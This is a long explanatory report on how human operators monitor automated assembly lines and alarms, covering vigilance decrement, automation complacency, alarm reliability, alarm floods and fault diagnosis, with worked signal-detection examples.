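Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion, c, is zero for a watcher with no bias toward or against reporting a fault, and positive for one who is reluctant to report.

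Suppose an operator's hit rate falls from 80% to 60% during a shift, while the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%.

| | Early in the shift | Late in the shift |
|---|---|---|
| z(hits) | 0.842 | 0.253 |
| z(false alarms) | −1.645 | −2.054 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.49 | 2.31 |
| Criterion c | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The operator can still tell faulty products from good ones almost as well as before, but has become much less willing to report a fault. A manager who counted only the faults caught would probably conclude that the operator had stopped paying attention.

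Greater caution in reporting faults can be worthwhile, depending on the costs of misses and false reports. In 1,000 assemblies with ten faulty ones, the operator catches eight and wrongly reports about 50 good ones early in the shift, but catches six and wrongly reports about 20 later. At the operator's criterion, a faulty product is e^(c·d′) times as likely as a good one to produce the same impression, which is 2.7 times early in the shift and 8 times late in it. In theory, the best criterion is the one at which this ratio equals the odds against a fault, here 99 to 1, divided by the cost of a miss relative to a false report. The early criterion is best if a miss costs about 36 times as much as a false report, and the late one if it costs about 12 times as much.

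### Whether sensitivity falls too

Researchers disagreed from the start about how time on watch affects human observers. As Klein and Feltmate recount, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in 1963 and 1965 that it changed the criterion, an observer's readiness to report a signal, but not d′, the ability to tell signals from noise. In 1963, however, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor published results in which d′ fell consistently.

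Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist who worked on both vigilance and automation, explained part of the conflict in 1979 by distinguishing between kinds of task. Subjects heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they had to compare with a remembered standard. Sensitivity fell only for those who compared from memory at the faster rate. Hits and false alarms declined in all four groups, which suggests that the subjects became more cautious.

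A larger analysis by Judi See and colleagues in 1995 found that loss of sensitivity was much more common. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of the 138 conditions they combined from 42 studies, with an average effect of 0.73 on a standardized scale. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of this loss could be an artifact. A watcher who raises almost no false alarms at first can hardly raise fewer later, so growing caution appears only as missed signals, and the usual formulas can make this look like a loss of sensitivity. To draw more false alarms, they asked subjects to pick out names of four-legged animals and mixed in names of other creatures as lures. When they compared responses to the targets and lures alone, they found a shift in the criterion but no change in sensitivity.

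The watcher may also have stopped looking. Jerison and Pickett raised this possibility in 1963, but it is hard to distinguish from poorer sensitivity or greater caution, since a person who looks away for a minute makes neither hits nor false alarms. McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signals to tell the three apart and found evidence of all of them. Other researchers applied the method to a large data set in 2022 and found that lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some reported losses are artifacts but that rejecting all of them is unwarranted.

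Parasuraman's analysis tied the loss of sensitivity to events no more than 2.5 seconds apart. An assembly operator who checks each finished product on a 6-second cycle has a slower task than that, and will probably miss faults mainly by growing cautious or looking away. If the same operator tries to watch all ten stations, 100 parts go in each minute, and a loss of sensitivity becomes more likely.

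### Underload, depletion and expectation

The traditional explanation is underload, in which too little happens and the watcher's arousal sinks. In 1997, Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed a variant in which repetition makes people respond mindlessly and withdraw their attention from the task. The effects of stimulants support some role for arousal. Caffeine and the drug modafinil can substantially reduce the decrement but do not remove it, according to *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026). Caffeine also reduces the decrement in jumping spiders, which suggests that the cause is not simply people's boredom with psychology experiments.

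Other researchers argue that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003), in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, tested this account against Robertson's. For 50 minutes, 64 students played quality inspectors at an electronics plant. Each "part" was a large green dot between two small ones. Parts appeared 20 times a minute, for a fifth of a second each. The small dots were equally far from the center except in the 5% of parts that were damaged, where one was farther out. Half of the students pressed a key only for damaged parts. The other half pressed it only for good parts, a routine that Robertson's group had designed to encourage mindlessness.

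Detections declined in both groups, though less steeply in the group with the supposedly mindless task. Both groups rated their mental workload almost equally, near the top of the scale, and reported more worry and distress than students who sorted cards for four minutes. Grier and colleagues concluded that the watchers had been making an effort. The result is evidence against the idea that they had stopped paying attention for the whole session. It is weaker evidence that their attention had run out, because a questionnaire at the end cannot show whether the effort came before, during or after the misses. The card sorters also worked for only a twelfth of the time, which could partly explain their lower distress.

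Physiological measurements avoid some of the problems of questionnaires. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a 1971 experiment in which Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues had people spend three hours either watching for brighter lights or doing a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals. Stress hormones rose in both groups, including the watchers, who had almost nothing to do.

Changing expectations could explain the growing caution even if attention does not fail. James Deese suggested in 1955 that watchers continually estimate how often signals come, and Angus Craig later argued that they adjust how often they report signals to match. In the worked example, the operator makes almost six reports for every real fault early in the shift and between two and three later. Craig found signs of this adjustment in 30 published studies, where subjects typically started out expecting too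 many signals. However, expectation does not easily explain why a telephone call restores performance, since the watcher learns nothing from the call about how often signals come.

These accounts can all be partly right, as Klein and Feltmate think, but they imply different designs for the operator's job. The operator needs more to do if the main cause is underload, and less if it is depletion. If the main cause is expectation, the operator needs more faults to find, or better information about how many there are.

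### Complacency

Someone who supervises a machine usually has other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people monitor automation while doing other tasks. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 subjects used a flight simulator on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for engine malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the subjects had to catch those themselves.

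For some subjects, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught about 88% of malfunctions) or low (about 56%). For the others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, subjects whose routine had constant reliability detected about 33% of its failures, compared with about 82% for those whose routine's reliability changed. In a second experiment, subjects had no other tasks and detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability.

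Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency, meaning that people check an automatic system less often than its actual reliability warrants. Overconfidence in a good machine cannot fully explain it, because some people in the constant group had a system that missed almost half of the malfunctions. Perhaps they saw less reason to check again because the system's reliability did not change.

The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that people who rarely check a reliable system may be behaving sensibly. Suppose each check causes a loss k, faults occur at a rate λ, and each undetected fault causes a loss h per minute. An operator who checks every T minutes finds a fault after T/2 minutes on average, so the total loss per minute is k/T + λhT/2. This is lowest when T = √(2k/λh). If the loss from a check is a tenth of the loss from a minute of undetected fault, the operator should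 check every two minutes when a machine fails every 20 minutes. For a machine that fails a hundred times less often, the best interval is 20 minutes. Faults will then go unnoticed for ten minutes on average, and an experiment with a short time limit would count almost all of them as misses.

Missed faults alone do not prove complacency. A researcher also has to know how often the person checked the automation and how often they should have. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best checking rate for a flight simulation with one automated task and compared it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others. But their efficiency improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have reduced it.

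Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) defended the concept of complacency in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and tied it to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The evidence that operators miss failures under heavy workload seems solid, but the term "complacency" is more doubtful because it implies that the operator is at fault, when the cause may be a job that requires looking in two places at once. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, notes in *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, that a widely used classification of human error lists complacency without defining it.

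### How well the results apply to factories

The experiments left out most of what happens in a normal working day. Grier's students, for example, sat alone in a soundproof booth without watches or telephones. Critics argue that experienced people in real jobs can compensate with their knowledge of the system, a point that Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks in published experiments on drivers' vigilance. Results have also differed between complicated and simple displays. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decrement, although the subjects still missed many signals.

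*Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review of sentry duty for Sandia National Laboratories, points out that the problem began outside the laboratory. US soldiers on three hours of simulated sentry duty took longer to notice pop-up targets as time passed. Sharpe and colleagues cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. They take its large effect sizes to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. That claim is too strong because the measure they quote, partial eta squared, leaves out variation due to other factors, which in repeated tests usually includes differences between people.

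Studies of factory inspection are closer to assembly work. When the psychologist John Swets reviewed about 30 newer applications of signal detection theory in 1977, roughly half were industrial. Across the field, watchers consistently became more cautious about reporting over time, and a loss of sensitivity was less common. An inspection study by Craig and Peter Colquhoun likewise found that a falling report rate could explain a substantial decline in detections. These results apply fairly directly to a person who judges finished motors at the end of a robot line, but less well to an operator who walks around the line, because an inspector handles one item after another and knows where to look.

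*Vigilance and Target Detection* lists robotic manufacturing among the jobs that depend on vigilance, but none of the experiments it describes took place beside a robot. The nature of the job still suggests some differences. The operator of the ten-station line has to clear a jam about every two and a half minutes. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decrement. Jenkins's subjects did not have to pull out screws during their interruptions, but Mackworth's telephone call was not a rest either. Frequent small stops may therefore help an operator stay alert, even though they are a nuisance for production.

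Short stops also draw the operator's attention away from everything else. This does no harm on a single line whose stations move together, because a jam stops them all. But an operator with six independent machines, each running for five minutes between 30-second stops, spends about half the shift clearing them while the other machines keep running. That job is closer to the task in Parasuraman's flight simulator than to watching Mackworth's clock, and the greater danger is that the operator misses silent faults while busy elsewhere.

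As robots improve, the job becomes more like the clock test. A robot that met Figure AI's target of zero interventions per shift would leave its attendant with little to do but watch, which is how some robot operators later described their work. The vigilance decrement is therefore probably a bigger problem on a line that runs well than on one that runs badly. That inference rests on experiments with other tasks, and *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) still offers researchers basic guidance on how to run vigilance studies in workplaces.

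Loud continuous noise does little to impair a person's monitoring of one thing, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, but above about 90 decibels it impairs people who have to watch several. It also draws attention toward the places where signals are most likely and makes people more confident in their judgments. An operator in a loud hall might watch the feeder that often jams and overlook a rare fault at another station. Lost sleep makes all of this worse on night shifts, especially in the early morning.

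### Breaks, rotation and artificial faults

Rest has the longest record of any remedy, starting with Mackworth's half-hour break. It is less clear how often operators need a break. The researchers who tested the sentries recommended limiting duty to an hour at a time, while Sharpe and colleagues report that industry has no agreed limit for continuous monitoring.

Rotation replaces rest with other work, so a plant can introduce it without hiring anyone. The three attendants in the Cranfield plan would have spent far more time loading parts than dealing with faults, so they could easily have taken turns to watch. But Sharpe and colleagues say researchers still need to compare structured rotation with training and other ways of improving performance. Changing tasks can also make performance worse at first. In an experiment by Jonathan Gluckman, people who went from two watching tasks to one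 did worse immediately afterward than people who had done the single task throughout. An operator who comes straight from a demanding job may need a few minutes to settle.

If supervisors mix in artificial faults as test cases, the watcher sees faults more often, comes to expect them, and should report them more readily. Laboratory studies support this idea. People detect more signals when signals are frequent, and those who train with frequent signals go on to detect more when signals become rare. But Baddeley and Colquhoun found in 1969 that more frequent signals increased false alarms as well as hits.

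In the worked example, suppose artificial faults bring the tired operator's criterion back from 0.90 to 0.40 and leave sensitivity at 2.31. Hits rise from 60% to 77%, and false alarms from 2% to 6%. In 1,000 assemblies with ten real faults, the operator catches about two more of them and wrongly reports about 40 more good products. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to check a good motor and to ship a bad one. Artificial faults are also much easier to insert as test pictures on an inspection screen than as bad screws in a feeder, where they may jam the line.

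Telling people which of their reports were right improves performance in many experiments. On an assembly line, someone first has to check whether the reports were right, and the result may not be known until final testing. A simpler change, based on Parasuraman's distinction between tasks, is to place a good assembly next to the conveyor so that the operator can compare each product with it instead of relying on memory.

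A second watcher does not always help. Some experiments found that teams did better than individuals, some found no advantage, and at least one found that teams did worse. If two people each caught 60% of faults and missed faults independently, together they would catch 84%, though their false reports would almost double. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that real pairs can fall short of this because each watcher may assume that a colleague or the machine will catch what they miss. This explanation also applies to people who check the output of AI systems.

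In a 1981 experiment by Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider, subjects who practiced long enough to detect signals automatically showed no vigilance decrement. Such training suits a fault that always looks the same, such as a missing screw, better than the unfamiliar faults that engineers leave to people because they cannot predict them. Whiffs of peppermint have also raised detection rates, although the watchers felt no less strained. For faults that engineers can define in advance, the more common solution is a sensor that sounds an alarm, which helps only if the alarm is reliable enough for the operator to act on it.

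## Alarms and how operators respond to them

An automatic alarm compares a measurement with a limit. For example, a controller might raise an alarm when a robot's motor reaches 80°C. If the temperature hovered around 80°C, the alarm would keep switching on and off, so engineers add a margin called hysteresis. With a margin of 5 degrees, the alarm comes on at 80°C and goes off only below 75°C. *OperAItor* (2026), which has AI agents run a simulated chemical plant, uses hysteresis in a set of 22 alarms.

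When the alarm comes on, a lamp flashes or a horn sounds until the operator acknowledges it, usually by pressing a button. In process plants, this silences the horn and turns the flashing light steady until the condition returns to normal, according to the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021). Acknowledging an alarm doesn't fix the fault, so the operator still has to judge whether the alarm is real, find its cause and act. In the simulated chemical plant, if nobody does so in time, an interlock trips at a further limit and the plant eventually stops.

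Assembly machines often stop at the same moment they raise an alarm, with no earlier warning. A robot that detects no screw in its gripper, for example, cannot usefully continue. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LMT*, studied alarm records from machines that pick up computer chips, place them in test sockets and sort them into trays. These machines handle parts much as assembly robots do, but do not join them. Typical alarms reported a device stuck at a test head or a shuttle unable to leave its starting position. The machine often stopped at the first alarm, and operators fixed the problem before it ran again.

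### Machines that stop themselves

Many factory machines carry a stack light, a column of colored lamps visible from across the hall. An operator tending six machines can look up and see which one needs attention. This shortens the time it takes to notice a stop, a delay that the machine interference model omits.

Toyota made self-stopping machines a principle of production under the name *jidoka*. The company traces the idea to Sakichi Toyoda, the father of its founder, who built a loom that stopped when a thread broke. One weaver could then tend many looms, because an unwatched loom no longer kept weaving bad cloth. A worker on Toyota's assembly lines who sees a problem can also call for a stop by pulling a cord, which lights a signal board called an *andon* and summons a team leader. If the two cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops.

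Stopping for every defect reduces output at first. The ten-station line in Boothroyd's example makes about 456 good products and 24 faulty ones an hour, because only half of its defective parts jam the line. If perfect sensors stopped the line for the other half as well, downtime would rise from 20% to 33%, and the line would make 400 products an hour, all good. The plant would lose 56 good products an hour to avoid 24 faulty ones. Toyota reasons that stops should become rarer because each one reveals a cause that people can remove, though this assumes that the sensors are right.

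### Why good detectors can give mostly false alarms

Suppose a camera checks every product at the end of a line, and one product in 1,000 is faulty. The camera has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 products, 100 are faulty, and the camera reports 99 of them. It also reports 999 of the 99,900 good products. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

This share is the predictive value of the alarm, the probability that there is a real fault, given that the alarm has sounded. If p is the share of faulty products, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

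predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate applies to far more products than the hit rate does, so raising the hit rate from 99% to 100% would make almost no difference. Engineers can instead raise the threshold so that the camera reports only products that look clearly wrong. In the table, the camera's sensitivity is constant (d′ = 4.65), and only the threshold and the fault rate change.

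| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Real alarms, 1 fault in 100 | Real alarms, 1 in 1,000 | Real alarms, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 90% | 49% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 99% | 89% | 45% |

With one fault in 1,000, most alarms are real at the strictest setting, but the camera misses about 18 faults in every 100 instead of one. Better production also lowers the share of alarms that are real. If a plant buys better screws and cuts its faults from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the share of real alarms from the same camera at the same setting falls from 9% to 1%. The operator will probably think the camera has got worse.

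False alarms do more damage when they stop the machine. On the ten-station line, one part in 100 is defective. A sensor at each station that detected 99% of defective parts and gave false alarms on 1% of good ones would cause one false stop for every real one. If each took 30 seconds to clear, the line would be down half the time.

Requiring two detectors to agree greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are independent. Two such cameras would together catch 98% of the faults and wrongly report only one good product in 10,000, which raises the predictive value from 9% to 91%. But a smear of grease on a good product may cause both cameras to report a fault, and then the second camera adds little.

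### The alarm and the operator as a pair

In most plants, an automatic monitor is the first detector and a person is the second. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed this arrangement mathematically, using automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms as examples. The monitor makes a first decision from noisy data. When it sounds an alarm, the person examines the data, confirms or rejects the alarm, and acts. The monitor and the person receive information through partly correlated channels, so they tend to make errors on the same occasions.

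Sorkin and Woods showed that the threshold at which an alarm works best by itself, which designers usually choose, is not the best one for the alarm and operator together. An invented example shows why. The camera again inspects products of which one in 1,000 is faulty, and shipping a faulty product costs as much as throwing away 20 good ones. Either the camera discards products by itself, or an operator checks every product it reports, confirming 98% of the real faults and wrongly rejecting 2% of the good products. The operator's errors are independent of the camera's, and checking costs nothing. Losses are expressed as the equivalent number of good products per 100,000 made.

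| Camera's false-alarm rate | Loss, camera alone | Loss, camera and careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,998 | 142 |
| 1% | 1,019 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 218 | 158 |
| 0.01% | 360 | 384 |

Of these four settings, 0.1% is best for the camera alone, and 1% is best for the camera and operator together. When an operator reviews the camera's alarms, a false alarm leads to an extra inspection rather than a lost product, but the operator never sees a fault that the camera misses. The camera should therefore report more doubtful cases than it would if it worked alone.

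This holds only if the operator actually checks the products. At the 1% setting, 1,098 products need a check instead of 194. If a busy operator checked only half of them and passed the rest, the loss would be about 1,040, nearly five times that of the best camera with no operator. Sorkin and Woods found that the performance of the whole system depends heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacts with the way the person monitors. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by setting the threshold to suit the operator's workload. Their result is mathematical, so it applies to assembly lines as well as cockpits, but using it to choose a threshold requires measuring how carefully operators check at each alarm rate.

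### Experiments with unreliable alarms

Psychologists have measured how people respond as alarms become less reliable, mostly by testing students at computers. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-and-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, with green, yellow or red signals and matching sounds from airliner cockpits. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. The other 10% tended to answer all of them or none.

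Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell which alarms are true. If 75% of alarms are true, an operator who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while one who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. If missing a fault does much more harm than a wasted check, answering every alarm may be best even when few are true.

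In the camera example, an operator who matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true would answer only 9% of the alarms at the 1% setting, and the loss would rise from 80 to about 1,830. The strictest setting would then be the best of the four for the operator and camera together, with a loss of 558, but the plant would still do better to let the camera discard products by itself. These figures extrapolate beyond the experiment, which tested only alarms that were true at least a quarter of the time.

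People also respond more slowly to warnings that are less likely to be true. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) reports a preliminary experiment in which bonuses and penalties depended on participants' accuracy on a tracking task and their speed in responding to warnings. Participants responded quickly when the predictive value (the probability that a warning was true) was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middle-to-low values, response times split into a fast group and a slow group, as if participants sometimes dropped the tracking task at once and sometimes finished what they were doing first. These strategies were close to the best available given the payments.

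Getty's participants thus appear more sensible than Bliss's, possibly because they knew from the payments exactly what a late response would cost. Shop-floor operators seldom have such figures. Getty's result implies that telling operators to respond faster will probably achieve little if most alarms are false. Making alarms more accurate or checks quicker changes which response is sensible.

In other experiments, people adjusted less completely. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants adapted only partly to how informative a warning was and kept responding to uninformative ones until the end of the experiment. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes a similar pattern in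 earlier research, in which people became more willing to report a fault after an automated aid reported one, but shifted their criterion less than they should have.

These studies distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is leaving the process alone while the alarm is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, and missed faults weaken reliance. Making an alarm less sensitive to restore compliance may therefore lead operators to start checking the machine when no alarm has sounded, which takes attention away from their other work.

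In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) tested the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Student pilots kept a cursor on target while an imperfect alert helped them spot aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the alert produced 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 events. In the second, with a lower threshold, it produced 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that an alert that misses events can harm performance more than one that raises false alarms.

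Their result does not extend easily to an assembly alarm that detects rare faults and is right only 9% of the time it sounds. More than half of the events in the experiment were real conflicts, so even the alert with more false alarms was right 72% of the time it sounded. Wickens and Colcombe also cite Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when false alarms are relatively few.

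An alarm can also indicate how certain the detection is. Wickens and Colcombe tested an alert with a "maybe" level between alarm and silence. In their first experiment, pilots responded faster with it when tracking was easy but more slowly when tracking was hard, and it had no overall benefit. Sorkin and two colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite, with better performance on the alerted task when tracking was difficult.

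When an assembly machine stops itself, the operator can restart it without inspecting it, an option none of these participants had. Nobody can ignore a stopped line for long, so operators who distrust the alarm probably press restart quickly. The line then assembles the product with the fault that the sensor had caught.

### Alarm floods and the process-industry guides

In a chemical plant, one failed pump can push pressures, temperatures and levels past their limits within minutes, and each triggers its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre defines a flood as beginning when alarms come faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

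Two documents, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, set the usual limits. EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based body of industrial companies, and its fourth edition was published in 2024. ISA-18.2 is an American standard for the process industries. According to the equipment maker ABB, the guide first appeared in 1999 and the standard in 2009, and they profoundly changed how engineers design alarms.

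The IChemE Safety Centre gives the main benchmarks from the guide's third edition and the standard's 2016 version. In steady running, an operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor, because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the measurement turn back toward normal. The standard sets limits of ten alarms in the worst ten minutes and less than 1% of the time in alarm flood. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because operators can't use priority to decide what to do first if high-priority alarms sound all day.

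To reduce the alarm load, engineers first look for "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat often and needlessly, and fix many of them by widening the margin or adding a short delay. Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it temporarily. Designers can also suppress an alarm when it is irrelevant, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately switched off. Each method can cause operators to miss a real fault, which is why shelving normally has a time limit. A sensor can also fail silently, and the alarm system would then need its own alarm, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out.

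An alarm system can come close to its target alarm rate even when most of its alarms are false. On a line with a 6-second cycle, the camera whose alarms are real 9% of the time would sound about 1.1 times every ten minutes, which almost meets the target for steady running.

### How far the limits fit assembly

The IChemE Safety Centre limits its benchmarks to process industries with central control rooms and advises other industries to recalibrate them. Boothroyd's line, for example, stops four times every ten minutes, which is twice the rate that counts as poor, but each stop takes the operator half a minute instead of ten minutes. An operator with four such lines would clear about 14 jams every ten minutes, which would be a constant alarm flood by the numerical definition. Clearing them would take about 41 minutes of every hour. That is a heavy load, but the jams are separate small jobs,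 whereas the alarms in a chemical plant's flood can all be symptoms of one fault. For assembly, the time each alarm takes is probably a better basis for a limit than the number of alarms.

*Optimization paper production through digitalization by developing an assistance system* (2022) contrasts packaging, where operators face many machine stops, with process plants, where they mainly adjust settings. Most methods for filtering alarm floods come from the chemical industry. In *Investigating the Adaptability of Alarm Root-Cause Analysis Methods for Discrete Process Types* (2024), Lahrsen, Vogel-Heuser and colleagues adapted one of these methods to a packaging machine. They had to allow for periods when parts of the machine are idle, and for differences in how long faults last and how operators handle the machine.

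Alarm floods also occur outside chemical plants. *A Distributed Framework for Knowledge-Driven Root-Cause Analysis on Evolving Alarm Data* (2023) analyzed 1.8 million alarms from 450 days at a plant that makes nonwoven fabric, a process closer to papermaking than to assembly. If the plant ran around the clock, that is an average of 28 alarms every ten minutes, though many of the logged alarms may not have required an operator's response. *Temporal analysis of event-discrete alarm data for improved manufacturing* (2020) warns that, in manufacturing more generally, the number of alarms could overwhelm even experienced machine operators. *Defining and Validating Similarity Measures for Industrial Alarm Flood Analysis* (Fullen, Schuller and Niggemann, 2017) points out that floods also lengthen downtime, because the operator has to find the original fault among its consequences before repairing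 anything.

Starting with the first alarm can mislead operators. In *Exploring challenges of alarm root-cause analysis across varying production process types*, Vogel-Heuser, Fay and colleagues (2024) compared a continuous plant, two discrete plants and a hybrid plant, and noted that the earliest alarm is not necessarily the root cause. On an assembly line, a station that runs out of parts may raise its alarm before the slow feeder that caused the shortage.

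Machines that halt themselves soon stop producing alarms, which partly protects operators from alarm floods but leaves engineers with little data. Xiao and colleagues studied the chip-testing machines using 97 alarms from one week. Their method uses a language model to judge from each alarm's wording whether it sounds like a cause or a symptom, then checks that guess against the timing of the alarms. In a simulation with only 50 alarms from five parts of a chemical plant, the method found 93% of the true causal links, and 22% of the links it proposed were wrong. Using timing alone, it found 88% of the true links, but 45% of the proposed links were wrong and would have misled an operator who followed them.

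## Finding the fault and taking over

After an alarm or a stop, the operator usually knows which station has halted but not why. If a robot keeps dropping screws, the screws may be bad, the feeder may have shifted, or the gripper may be worn. Picking up the dropped screw and restarting gets the line moving, but the line will soon stop again if the gripper is worn.

To find the cause, people gather information, form a hypothesis and test it, often several times. Then they repair the fault and run the machine to check the repair. The order of the tests can greatly affect how long the search takes. Suppose that 60% of such stops come from bad screws, which take 10 seconds to check, 30% from the feeder, which takes two minutes, and 10% from the gripper, which takes five. An operator who checks them in that order finds the cause in about a minute and a half on average (10 + 0.4 × 120 + 0.1 × 300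 = 88 seconds). In the reverse order, the search takes almost seven minutes on average. It is quickest to start with the cause with the highest probability per minute of checking, which requires knowing how often each cause occurs on that particular machine.

That knowledge comes mostly from experience. *Diagnosing Faults in Different Technical Systems* (2023) draws on interviews with five experts on cars and four on packaging machines. A car's computer stores fault codes, and a repair shop's software gives the correct value for each measurement. People who diagnose packaging machines have few such reference values and rely largely on their senses. In one scenario, chocolate bars were coming out broken. The technician inspected the area of the machine that had broken bars before, pushed a bar through by hand to feel the strain on it, and then looked at the incoming bars, which already had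 fine cracks. Robotic assembly is closer to packaging than to car repair, because people can watch the mechanism at work and the fault often lies in the parts being assembled.

Morrison and Upton (1994) write in *Fault Diagnosis and Computer Integrated Manufacturing Systems* that diagnosis took up a growing share of operators' jobs as manufacturing systems became more complex. They found so little research on how people diagnosed faults in such systems that they turned to studies from power generation and other industries.

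### Six and a half minutes at a circuit-board machine

*Problem-Solving at a Circuit-Board Assembly Machine* (1996) is one of the few close descriptions of people diagnosing an assembly robot. Kleifgen and Frenz-Belken spent three months observing and videotaping workers at a small plant on the US West Coast that assembled circuit boards to order. They analyzed six and a half minutes in which a machine operator and his supervisor dealt with two faults under great time pressure. The machine, which used a robotic arm to take components from feeders and place them on the board, was building the first of a batch of large prototype boards for a computer company.

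The arm normally moved with a steady rhythm, and when its sound suddenly changed, the two men looked at the feeders. The arm was failing to pick up a component. They formed a hypothesis about the cause and confirmed it by measuring components on the feeder. They challenged each other's ideas for adapting a machine part until they agreed on a solution, then compared their measurements with the numbers on the machine's screen. One traced loops across the board with his finger to show where components already in place would conflict with those still to be placed. They then changed a series of numbers in the program.

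The other fault was a component larger than its space on the board. No repair to the machine could fix this, so the workers recommended that the customer change the design. During the episode, they also consulted a blueprint of the board and the customer's list of materials.

Kleifgen and Frenz-Belken used the case to challenge the belief that operators of computerized machines mainly monitor them and have little use for their senses. One episode shows that some operators still need their eyes, ears and hands, but not how typical this is. Faults of this kind are also more likely on the first board of a new design than in a long run. Still, the case involves a real assembly robot, and it suggests that operators moved to a quiet control room might miss audible signs of a fault. The change in the arm's sound drew the workers' attention even if they were not looking at the feeder.

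Such episodes also keep an operator from attending to other machines. If each of six machines runs for an average of five minutes before stopping, then while the operator spends six and a half minutes on one, between three and four of the other five will stop, on average.

### Troubleshooting in computer-controlled plants

Susan Bereiter and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University studied harder faults that require a specialist. Their project, funded from September 1986 to February 1988 according to the grant database Grantome, combined records from a plant with an experiment on professional troubleshooters.

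Bereiter and Miller (1987), in *Investigating Downtime and Trouble-Shooting in Computer-Controlled Production Systems*, analyzed failure records from a computer-controlled process in the car industry. The records showed that downtime was a problem and that a major reason was poor maintainability, meaning that the equipment was hard to restore after a failure. They also supported the view of people in the industry that the main difficulty was tracing failures through the computers that controlled the process.

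Faster diagnosis can reduce downtime more than faster repair when finding a fault takes longer than fixing it. Suppose a machine runs for ten hours between failures, and a specialist then needs 45 minutes to find the fault and 15 to fix it. The machine is down 9% of the time. Halving the repair time with better tools reduces downtime only to 8%, while halving the time spent finding the fault with better information reduces it to 6%.

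Bereiter and Miller then studied how specialists search for faults. They asked expert troubleshooters how they divided their time between finding and fixing faults, which information helped most, and what was missing. They also watched people diagnose real faults on the plant floor and asked them to explain their reasoning immediately afterward. For *A Field-Based Study of Trouble-Shooting in Computer-Controlled Manufacturing Systems* (Bereiter and Miller, 1989), they broke each episode into activities and recorded what source of information the person consulted in each one, what they believed, what they did, and the reason they gave. Asking immediately reduces forgetting, though people may still describe a search as more orderly than it was.

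The troubleshooters often consulted the displays of the process control computers, but these were only one of many sources of information they used. The workers at the circuit-board machine similarly moved back and forth between the screen, the drawings and the parts. Putting all the diagnostic information on a screen may therefore improve only a small part of the search for the fault.

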